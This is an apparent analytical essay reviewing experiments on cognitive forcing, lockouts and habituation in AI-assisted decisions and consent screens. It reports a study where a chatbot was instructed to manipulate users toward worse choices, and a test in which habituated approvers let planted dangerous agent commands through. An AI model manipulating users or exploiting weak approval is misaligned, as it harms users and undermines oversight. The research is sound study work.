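The printed figures give *G* = 0.19 and *D* = 0.01, but before rounding *D* could be anything from 0, which puts the threshold at exactly 25%, to 0.02, which puts it at about 16%. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding does. Each of the two overall averages has a standard error of 0.02, so *D* could plausibly be anywhere from −0.045 to 0.065. At the lower value the threshold would be about 39%, and at the higher value forcing would do better even with a system that was never wrong. The averages also come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, so weighting them by three-quarters and one-quarter is only approximately right.

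The same method gives higher thresholds for the paper's other scores.

| Score | Explanations, advice right | Explanations, advice wrong | Forcing, advice right | Forcing, advice wrong | Forcing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Carbohydrate reduction | 46.6% | 3.0% | 43.1% | 11.4% | 29% |
| Flavour similarity | 45.9% | 3.4% | 42.4% | 11.3% | 31% |
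| Full answer right | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 44% |

The full answer has the highest threshold because it rewards people for following the AI system. Whenever the system identified the right ingredient, its top suggestion was by definition the best replacement, which participants were unlikely to find on their own.

These thresholds treat every mistake as equally bad. If missing the right ingredient because of wrong advice is *k* times as bad as missing it despite good advice, the threshold for finding the ingredient becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19*k*). When *k* is 5, forcing does more good than harm once the system is wrong more than one time in 20. *k* could easily be that high in medicine, where accepting a wrong recommendation might harm a patient and questioning a right one might only cause a delay.

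An AI system can also be so unreliable that people are better off without it. On the same assumptions, people working alone would find the ingredient about 40% of the time on questions the system got right and 49% of the time on questions it got wrong. They would do better than people using the forcing designs once the system was wrong about 55% of the time. In practice, people would probably notice how bad the system was and stop listening to it sooner.

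These results don't account for the time spent. In the wait design, participants waited a total of six minutes over 12 questions. If the wait worked as well as the average of the three designs, those six minutes would lead to 0.12 more correct ingredients, or one for every 50 minutes of waiting. Similarly, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under no time pressure who saw the advice immediately were faster than those who saw it later. The faster group relied more on wrong advice but was about as accurate overall.

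Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, such as when the AI system is uncertain. According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos have since built a system that chooses for each decision whether to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants using the version tuned for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation.

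### Trust moved less than reliance

After each block, participants rated several statements from 1 to 5, including "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." Trust averaged 3.91 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with forcing, not a significant difference. The experiment's main effect was a one-quarter drop in overreliance with forcing, which trust ratings alone would not have shown.

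Participants complained most clearly about complexity, which they rated at 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 with immediate explanations, a significant difference. They rated the interface with no AI as more complex than either, at 3.19. They were about equally willing to use the AI support frequently with forcing (3.62) and without forcing (3.78), and less willing to work without AI (3.13). Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the interventions, which is rather strong given that the 3.62 for forcing is above the middle of the scale.

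Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Comparing the designs offers little support for this, since the three forcing designs did not differ detectably in overreliance or ratings, and people found the task no more difficult with forcing (2.84) than with immediate explanations (2.86). The evidence is mainly correlational. When the advice was wrong, performance was better where people trusted the system less, liked it less and found the task harder.

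Trust was also positively correlated with overreliance in the choice of ingredient, but it had no significant correlation with following correct advice. Because participants rated their trust after the block, the correlation can't show whether low trust helped them notice the system's mistakes, such as overlooking a heap of rice, or whether noticing those mistakes lowered their trust.

### People who enjoy thinking

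Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mostly help people already inclined to think hard. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, a stable trait reflecting how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. Overall, the upper half found the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the lower half.

| | Lower half, explanations | Lower half, forcing | Upper half, explanations | Upper half, forcing |
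|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Full answer right, AI wrong | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.56 |

The researchers conclude that forcing benefited the upper half more and could therefore widen the gap between the groups. They base this on the falls in overreliance and the rise in correct full answers, which were significant only in the upper half. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. Both halves improved significantly at finding the ingredient, the lower by 17 percentage points and the upper by 21. The largest gap relative to its uncertainty is in full answers, where the upper half gained nine points and the lower half three. By a rough calculation from the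 standard errors, that difference is about one and a half times its own standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The upper half also followed wrong advice more often to begin with (77% against 50%), which is odd if people who enjoy thinking are more likely to check the advice. The lower half made many more mistakes of their own (38% against 16% with immediate explanations), so some of them may have been ignoring both the AI system and the plate. Forcing reduced the upper half's trust in the system and made them less keen to use it, while the lower half's ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might therefore accept stricter forcing and benefit from it, but they did not test this.

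### From advice to a confirm button

The forcing designs let people form an opinion before they saw the AI system's recommendation. The recommendation was then new information, and if it differed from their own guess, they had a specific disagreement to look into. A consent lockout, by contrast, comes after the person has already answered. In the lockout that Leimstädtner and colleagues tested, the only change at the end was that the button worked again.

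The update design looks more like a consent lockout, because participants made a choice and could then revise it. Between the two steps, though, they received a second opinion with reasons. An equivalent hospital form would show patients something they had not yet seen, such as a short statement that the donated records include psychiatric notes, rather than a countdown beside the choice they had just made.

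A designer could also copy the wait by delaying what the form suggests. For example, a hospital that recommends sharing all records could ask patients what they would be willing to share before showing them the recommendation. This would change nothing on a form with no recommendation and no default option. The experiment also gives designers a reason to consider dropping the recommendation, since people who never saw the wrong advice found the ingredient more often than people who saw it late (49% against 27%). The comparison with consent is loose because the AI system was right three-quarters of the time, and nobody can say how often a hospital's recommendation is right for a patient.

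The benefit may not extend to other settings, even those that involve AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), for example, found no detectable benefit from cognitive forcing in longer conversations with a manipulative chatbot.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) comes closer to a consent lockout, because it varied how long people had to decide after seeing an AI system's prediction. With more time, they disagreed more with wrong predictions, and average disagreement rose by 0.15 between the 10-second and 25-second conditions. But the people with ten seconds may have been rushed, and time pressure also lowered scores in the reasoning experiments by Isler and Yilmaz. Participants were also still making up their minds during the extra seconds, whereas a patient watching a grey Confirm button has already chosen. When participants were asked how often they had used all the time available, 15 of 47 answered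 "frequently" and 24 "occasionally".

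## Later tests of cognitive forcing with AI systems

Most later experiments have replaced a 30-second wait with a task, such as answering a question about the AI system's work or having people draft their own reply first. The results are mixed, and the clear fall in overreliance found in 2021 has been hard to replicate. This is despite the tasks requiring more effort than waiting for a greyed-out button, which ought to make people more likely to think.

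### Questions about an AI system's plan

AI tools that carry out long jobs often show the user a plan of the steps they will follow. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice its faults. In their experiment, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as an analysis of customer reviews of a productivity app. For each piece, they read the plan and the finished draft, then rated how ready the work was to use. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) and carried it into the draft.

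After the first rating, each person did one of four things, depending on their group:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** They picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI system must have assumed in choosing it.
- **What if (50 people).** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
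- **No question (60 people).** They pressed a button marked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted overreliance when the feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft.

This sequence is closer to a reflection prompt on a consent screen than anything in the 2021 experiment, because people had already seen everything and given a first verdict. The question sent them back to a particular line of the plan without adding any facts. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. The assumptions question led them to a step that relied on information missing from the source document.

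The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group had the highest. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.008) but small, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the two groups were similar in size, this means a gap of at most 19 percentage points. None of the groups given questions, including the one given both, differed significantly from the group given none. The results therefore show that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, which is a weaker finding than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing overreliance.

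A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret because it conflicts with the raw figures. The simple tests treat each person's judgements as independent, so the researchers also fitted a model that accounts for repeated judgements by the same person. In this model, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with the group that had no question (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002), which would mean that the question made feedback less accurate. But the assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, and the paper describes the model's ranking, which puts that group last, as consistent with them. The model also shows higher accuracy on flawed plans than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite.

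Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally fitted the model to mistakes instead of correct answers, but the published text doesn't show whether they did. If they did, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a mistake, and the model is the best evidence in the paper.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.39), though people found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together. They rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone, but the pair had no detectable effect on overreliance. According to the abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Of the 12 interviewees, who tried both, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. People's opinions therefore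 did not reliably indicate which design worked, though they were not the exact opposite of the results.

### Explanations with a piece missing

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people an incomplete explanation, hoping they would engage with it more. In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI system suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

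People who saw a partial explanation followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw none. Showing the complete solution worked even better, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog*.

That ranking does not fit the theory behind cognitive forcing well. If people benefited from the effort of working out the missing part, the partial explanation should have worked better than the full one. The cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes fits better, since a full explanation leaves less to work out and so makes a suggestion easier to check. Full explanations did not protect people in the 2021 experiment, but people could spot the mistake in that experiment only by comparing the explanation with the picture.

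The consent-screen equivalent of a partial explanation would be a summary that omits some terms so that patients work them out themselves. That would be hard to defend even if it made people think, and these results give no reason to try it.

### Fifteen seconds at a time

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of design friction, including one named Timer Lockout. An overlay hid the chatbot's answer. Sliding a control revealed the answer for 15 seconds, after which the overlay returned and people could slide the control again. Despite its name, the design did not impose a wait. It limited how long people could read at one time, unlike a consent lockout, which sets a minimum time before someone can act.

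The researchers had also tried hiding the answer until a long delay had passed. They dropped it before the experiment because the wait seemed too long for a short exchange with a chatbot and risked feeling like a punishment.

Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on questions such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI and one with each of the six designs. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Timer Lockout raised workload by 5.65 points and frustration by 7.54 points, while writing with no AI raised workload by 3.44 points. Paragraphs took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and a little over two minutes longer with Timer Lockout. Participants also wrote faster with no AI than with Timer Lockout.

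In return, people felt more ownership of what they had written, by 1.21 points on a five-point scale. Average recall on a test later in the session also rose, from 0.38 to 0.67, where 1 means that a person could reproduce all their points. The size of the increase is uncertain with so few people (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). People were not significantly better at picking out their own sentence from four options.

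The benefit may not have come from the 15-second windows, because the researchers had also disabled copying and pasting in this design. One participant said of the design, "I just wrote it myself." People who wrote without AI had an average recall of 0.88 and the strongest sense of ownership, so Timer Lockout seems to have moved people part of the way towards writing alone while making the work harder than it would have been without AI. Another participant described becoming preoccupied with the sudden loss of information. Some people made better use of the limit by asking for shorter answers they could read in time.

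The other five designs changed what people had to contribute or what they received. The table gives the changes relative to the ordinary chatbot.

| Design | What it required | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | A prompt of at least 20 words, for an answer about half as long | +5.73 | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| Elenchus | Working from the chatbot's questions, since it gave no answers | +5.59 | +2.25 | +0.40 |
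| Less is More | Working with one sentence per reply | +4.56 | +1.38 | +0.21 |
| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys to see the answer | +4.55 | +1.00 | +0.23 |
| User Echo | Drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's | +2.13 | +1.04 | +0.07 |

User Echo is the closest to the 2021 design in which people answered first. It added the least work but was the only one of the six without a significant gain in recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the chatbot still gave people finished prose to adopt after they had written their draft. Only Less is More and Elenchus, which never supplied a full answer, improved people's recognition of their own sentences. Some participants got around the rules. One met the word limit in Think Multiplier by typing long strings of repeated letters.

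None of this is direct evidence about overreliance, because the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers. Someone may remember a paragraph well and feel it is their own, but still have taken a false claim from the chatbot.

### Hallucinated answers

Hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact, are a harder test. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a multinational company to check a language model's replies to questions about matters such as maternity leave and travel rules. Each person handled eight questions, each with a reference document of about 555 words on average. Four of the replies sounded relevant but were hallucinations that the document did not support.

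The researchers assigned each person one of three designs and switched it on for half of the questions:

- **Formulate.** People wrote their own reply before seeing the model's, then submitted either one or a mixture.
- **Read First.** People saw the reference document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight.** Colours showed which sentences of the document most resembled the model's reply.

Highlight is an aid to checking, because it doesn't require people to do anything. The other two are closer to cognitive forcing, and both make it easier for people to notice a hallucination.

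Four of the researchers judged the submitted replies against a reference answer without knowing which design had been used. The designs improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. With about eleven people per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People who had already written a correct reply often added the model's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other, which the 2021 experiment could not have shown.

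In the 2021 experiment, participants had to choose one ingredient, so accepting the AI system's suggestion meant giving up their own. But someone writing text who isn't sure which of two statements is right can keep both, and the reader then gets a correct answer followed by a false one. Forming an independent judgement first protects people only if they then have to compare it with the advice and resolve any disagreement.

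Formulate may also have had a side effect. People assigned to it used more of the model's text when they didn't have to write first, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest they were making up for the earlier effort. If so, comparing the same person's replies with and without the design would exaggerate its benefit, because the design would have increased reliance in the replies without it.

### Biased advice and steering

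A mistake in a single reply can be checked against a document, but bias is harder to see because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. In an experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), published in *Scientific Reports*, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

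An earlier experiment suggests that changing how AI advice is presented might reduce bias even if more thought does not. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a study in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI advice, but when a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the advice was a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation.

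To decide fairly, people in that study evidently needed advice that left the decision to them, not extra time. A forcing design keeps the recommendation and leaves people to resist it, which is difficult when nothing about the individual case shows that it is unfair. The clinicians' training did not protect them either. Riva, interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate friction that would make consumers give up, but that doesn't mean the professionals would benefit from a forcing design.

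The experiment in *AI Watchdog* tested a different kind of bad advice, deliberate manipulation. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation, and the researchers instructed it to steer them at ten points. At one of these, it warmly described a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. For some participants, an animated dog beside the conversation barked when a separate system detected manipulation, and named the kind it suspected. One group could dismiss the warning, while another had to write a reply to it before continuing.

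People with no warning went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. The dismissible warning significantly reduced this to 53.7% (*p* = 0.004). With the compulsory reply the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other group. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a compulsory reply would work best. With about 30 people in each group, they can't say that the reply made the warning worse, but it didn't add much. The warning seems to have helped by giving people information just when they needed it.

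Forcing functions may sometimes worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found this effect.

### Help that adapts to the decision

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* how they built the adaptive system mentioned earlier, which chooses what help to give with each decision. They first had 142 people make a series of decisions about prescribing exercise, while the computer randomly picked one of four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice that appeared only on request.

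The researchers then used these records to learn which help worked best in which situation. Their method, Q-learning, estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for giving help *a* in situation *s*. In its standard form, the estimate should equal the average of

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward (here, whether the person decided correctly), *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the kinds of help *a*′ available then, and *γ* sets how much later decisions count. The situation included how certain the AI system was, an estimate of what the person already knew, and their need for cognition. For each new decision, the system gives the help with the highest estimated value.

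In both follow-up experiments, the version tuned for accuracy beat every other kind of support, including the usual recommendation with an explanation. People using it achieved complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI system together did better than either would alone. The results were weaker when the researchers rewarded learning instead of accuracy. People learned significantly more than with the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition.

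This is the strongest positive result since 2021, but it supports choosing the right help more than forcing, because the system could give a full recommendation when that seemed best and withhold it otherwise. The approach also requires an AI system that signals when it is uncertain. A language model that hallucinates fluently, or a risk score biased against one group, might give no such signal.

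The records also showed that people low in need for cognition seldom asked for advice when it was available on demand, while people high in it were more than twice as likely to ask. The on-demand design from 2021 may therefore leave people low in need for cognition without advice even when the advice is right.

An adaptive consent form would be harder to build because the method needs a score for each decision. The researchers could check an exercise prescription against a right answer, but a consent decision doesn't have one. A system that learned from acceptance rates instead would learn to get people to agree.

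### What happens to trust

Reducing overreliance does not require people to trust an AI system less. In the 2021 experiment, trust was only slightly lower with forcing, and the difference was not statistically significant. The later experiments can't confirm this because they either didn't measure trust or didn't report it separately for people with and without forcing. The table shows how much their measures differ.

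| Study | Counted as reliance | Closest measure of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (2021) | Choosing the AI system's wrong ingredient | Agreement with a statement about trusting its suggestions |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Accepting a flawed plan or draft in written feedback | Whether a rating of readiness changed |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Any of the model's text in the final reply | Ratings of the model's replies after all eight questions |
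| *AI Watchdog* | Accepting a suggestion the chatbot had steered people towards | A general questionnaire on attitudes to AI |
| Chen and Gero | Not measured | Not measured |

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's accuracy, so a good forcing design should lower people's trust in wrong outputs but not in right ones. Ghosh and colleagues could have shown whether this happened, because people rated both flawed and sound plans before and after the question. But they report only how often ratings changed, not whether they went up or down, so someone who lost trust in a sound plan would have counted the same as someone who spotted an error. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the group with no question (*p* = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people.

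Good calibration may do little to protect people from a model's errors. The employees who checked hallucinated replies rated the accuracy of the model's replies at 4.36 on average, on a scale from 1 (never accurate) to 7 (always accurate). Half the replies were accurate, so as a group the employees had judged the model about right. Their own replies still suffered from its hallucinations, because they couldn't identify the wrong replies just by knowing how often the model was wrong.

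People may also trust AI advice for the wrong reasons. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage advice more, and accepted it more readily, when it agreed with their own judgement. This matters for designs that make people answer first. An expert who is usually right can sensibly treat disagreement as a warning, but a person whose first answer is wrong may reject good advice because it disagrees and trust bad advice because it agrees. In *AI Watchdog*, people with more favourable attitudes to AI complied with the chatbot more often, but attitudes accounted for only about 5% of the variation in compliance (*r* = 0.22).

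Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but researchers don't agree on how to score it. Ashktorab and colleagues list several measures that researchers use, including the accuracy of the final decision, the share of wrong advice that people follow, and how often people follow any advice, right or wrong. One score can improve while another gets worse. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 25 of 100 questions, and people who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time. Without forcing, they follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and get 72.5 questions right. With forcing, they follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which cuts overreliance by a third but lowers the number of right answers to 60.

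A measure that Schemmer and colleagues call appropriateness of reliance avoids this problem. One score is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and the other is how often people who started with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Calculating either score requires recording each person's answer before the advice appears. Designs that make people answer first do this automatically, unlike designs that only make them wait.

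## What repeated exposure does to a forced pause

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but people see real prompts repeatedly, and a lockout that makes them think at first may eventually have no effect. Utz and colleagues (2019) reported in *(Un)informed Consent* that users of European websites had grown tired of cookie notices and that some had installed browser extensions to block them.

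### How people stop reading a prompt

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, add that the response eventually recovers when the stimulus stops, and that biologists find the same pattern in everything from animals to single cells. People can therefore habituate to a prompt without being lazy or careless. On a consent screen, they also learn a habit:

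1. A prompt appears, and the person reads at least some of it.
2. They accept, nothing bad happens, and they get what they came for.
3. After a few repetitions, they recognise the prompt by its look and know which button removes it.
4. Seeing the prompt is now enough to trigger the click.
5. One day the wording is different, and they click before noticing.

Data sharing is especially likely to produce this habit, because any harm usually comes much later. Someone who starts getting unwanted calls can rarely tell which click led to them.

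*Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly such a habit forms. In the first study, 19 people saw a picture with a word on each side and pressed the arrow key for the word that named it. The words swapped sides at random for 80 trials, stayed in place for the next 80, and then swapped at random again. Average response time fell from 1,158 to 722 milliseconds while the words stayed in place, then rose to 1,184 when the swapping resumed. People had probably stopped reading the words, which was sensible while the layout was fixed. In a second study, 18 people answered dialogs on their smartphones over 22 days and also became faster.

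Designers can disrupt a habit by changing how a prompt looks. Anthony Vance, a professor at Brigham Young University, told a security conference that small but noticeable changes make alerts harder to ignore (CIO, 2017). But the benefit may be temporary. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment in which a new warning design made people more alert, but they became habituated again when the old design returned. Disruption also causes mistakes. In the laboratory study by Garaialde and colleagues, the error rate rose from 2.4% to 7.6% when the words started moving again. A consent form that kept swapping its Accept and Refuse buttons would presumably make some people press the wrong one.

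Habits also seem to transfer from one prompt to another. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychology suggested the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell think that software licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks similar, and that the polite versions looked less familiar. They varied the dialog but not how often people had seen it, so habituation is their interpretation. If they are right, a patient who sees a hospital's consent form for the first time may already have a habit of accepting it. Lockouts would face the same problem if many websites adopted them, because people would learn on one site to wait out the lockout on the next.

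### Whether a lockout escapes habituation

A habitual click normally saves time, but it saves none during a lockout, even on the fiftieth exposure, because the button stays inactive until the lockout ends. However, people can also form habits around the wait. They may learn to press Confirm, look at another window for five seconds and press Confirm again, the task switching that Gould and colleagues recorded. The lockout would then delay people without getting them to read anything.

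Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways to keep people's attention on a dialog they see many times. They asked 872 people on Mechanical Turk to answer as many copies of one dialog as they could in five minutes. At first, only the Yes button worked, and a message in the dialog showed how many copies the person had dismissed. After about 150 seconds, the No button became active and the message changed to an instruction to press it to finish early. The researchers counted how many people pressed No the first time the new message appeared.

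| Dialog | Responded to the new message at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Message in yellow on black | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then swiping the mouse across the message | 43% |
| Moving highlight, then gradual reveal of the message | 56% |
| Swiping the mouse across the message | 58% |
| Moving highlight with a five-second lockout | 59% |
| Retyping the message | 73% |

Of the people shown the ordinary dialog, 61% never responded, even though the message later switched to capital letters. People with the slower designs had seen far fewer copies before the change, only about 22, but this doesn't explain the gap, because only 13% of another group who saw 22 copies of the ordinary dialog responded at once.

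The lockout seems to have worked well, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had told participants that good performance might let them finish early, and they excluded anyone who was inactive for 30 seconds, so participants had little chance to do anything else while they waited. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also suspect that people annoyed by the slower designs were more eager to try the No button. The lockout also included a moving highlight that drew attention to the message, unlike an ordinary countdown.

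Everyone in this experiment had seen the dialog many times before the change, so the results don't show whether the designs had become less effective. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) repeated it with additional groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. Without an attention-getting design, heavier exposure cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some of the attention-getting designs also became less effective. The only two that the researchers call resilient made people interact with the changed text itself, which retyping requires and a lockout doesn't.

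### What the five seconds added

An earlier experiment in the 2013 paper comes closer to isolating the effect of a delayed confirm button than any of the consent studies. Participants believed they were reviewing online games. The last game appeared to need a software update, and a fake Windows dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. Each of the 2,277 participants saw one of twelve versions of the dialog, and saw it only once.

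In two of these versions, moving the mouse to the Install button triggered a highlight that travelled to the publisher's name. One of them also disabled Install for five seconds, but they were otherwise identical, and Cancel always worked in both.

| | Highlight only | Highlight and lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the genuine software | 70% | 60% |
| Installed the suspicious software | 43% | 31% |
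| Installed the suspicious software and couldn't identify its publisher | 34% | 15% |

The fall from 34% to 15% is much larger than chance would normally produce in groups of about 95, and it means the lockout led fewer people to install the software without noticing who had made it. This is direct evidence that delaying a confirm button can make people read, at least when something on the screen shows them where to look.

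It is less clear that people decided better. The lockout reduced installations of genuine and suspicious software by about the same amount, and neither reduction is statistically reliable by itself. The share who installed the suspicious software and could identify its publisher roughly doubled, from 9% to 17%. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelt name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, a mistaken belief that more reading time doesn't correct.

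The researchers then tried a longer lockout on a dialog in which a game asked for extra permissions. With a five-second lockout, 27% of people granted access to all their files and 36% allowed a harmless website cookie to be stored. With ten seconds, these fell to 19% and 24%. The groups had only about 35 people each, but the extra wait seems to have made people less likely to grant either request without making them better at telling the risky one from the harmless one.

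### Two years in five emergency departments

The best long-term evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order for the wrong patient because they have the wrong record open. Green and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a dialog that required clinicians in five emergency departments to confirm the patient's identity each time they began a session of entering orders. They could confirm only after 2.5 seconds.

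To estimate errors, the researchers counted orders that a clinician placed, cancelled and then placed for a different patient. These orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before. The initial drop remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group, so a general decline in errors probably doesn't explain it.

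Clinicians looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, well over the minimum. They took slightly longer when they reported having the wrong patient (4.9 seconds against 4.1), so at least some of them were reading it. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the dialog took up 2.1 minutes a shift, which works out at about 30 dialogs. Someone who worked 150 shifts a year would have seen it around 9,000 times in two years. Even after this much repetition, habituation had apparently removed no more than about a sixth of the effect.

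The task helps to explain this. A clinician already knows which patient they mean to treat, so checking takes a glance, and a mismatch is clearly an error. The dialog also appeared before the clinician had entered any orders, when going back took almost no effort. A lockout on a consent form usually has neither advantage.

Staff turnover may also have helped. The departments were in teaching hospitals, according to The Hospitalist's summary, and trainees there come and go, so some of the clinicians counted in the second year had probably first seen the dialog only recently. The measure also misses any wrong order that nobody noticed.

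The study can't show how much the 2.5-second delay contributed, because no department had the dialog without it. A randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues, described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*, suggests that the dialog could have helped by itself. Some clinicians had to click once to verify the patient, and *Our Impact* mentions no compulsory wait for this group. Others had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering anything. Both designs reduced wrong-patient orders, and re-entering the details did so by 41%.

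Re-entry resembles the retyping that remained effective after repeated exposure in the laboratory. It also gets quicker with practice, unlike a timer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry at another hospital initially added 6.2 seconds to each session, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it.

### Fewer uses without better decisions

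For *LocknType*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) recruited 40 people, 23 years old on average, who wanted to use their phones less. After a week of normal use, participants spent two weeks with software that interrupted them with an obstacle whenever they opened a web browser, a social media app or an entertainment app from a personal list. The software interrupted each person an average of 657 times, or about 47 times a day.

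| What people had to do | Average time | App openings abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Press OK | 1.85 seconds | 13.1% |
| Type 10 digits | 7.2 seconds | 27.4% |
| Type 30 digits | 17 seconds | 47.5% |

The lightest version Kim and colleagues tested, which they call a pause, had no timer, so people could press OK as soon as they saw it. It took under two seconds but still stopped about one opening in eight, among people who had already decided they wanted to cut down. That figure is an average for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the effect faded.

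The heavier tasks stopped more app openings largely because they took more effort. In interviews, participants described weighing the typing against what they wanted from the app. One gave up on a game because 30 digits seemed too much for a ten-minute break, while another typed them because there was nothing else to do. Some of the abandoned uses were reasonable, such as looking up a celebrity's age while watching television with a parent. People also looked for ways to avoid the tasks, and one participant rotated among three browsers to avoid typing the longest number.

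Participants opened the targeted apps about half as often as before, but the total time they spent in them fell by only about 8%, a change that was not statistically significant. The average visit nearly doubled, from 84 to 158 seconds. When people abandoned an app, they turned off the phone about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they opened something else, and total time on the phone did not fall.

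A drop in app openings therefore doesn't show that people made better decisions, and neither would a drop in acceptances on a consent screen. The phone users at least wanted what the obstacle was meant to achieve, whereas people signing up for a service may not want to share less data.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write and run code may ask for permission far more often than websites do. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code asks developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Almost all these requests are presumably harmless, so approving them without reading is nearly always rewarded.

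In the planted-command test described earlier, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, though tiredness would produce much the same pattern. It is also unclear whether Anthropic randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Even 17% is a poor rate, though the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval.

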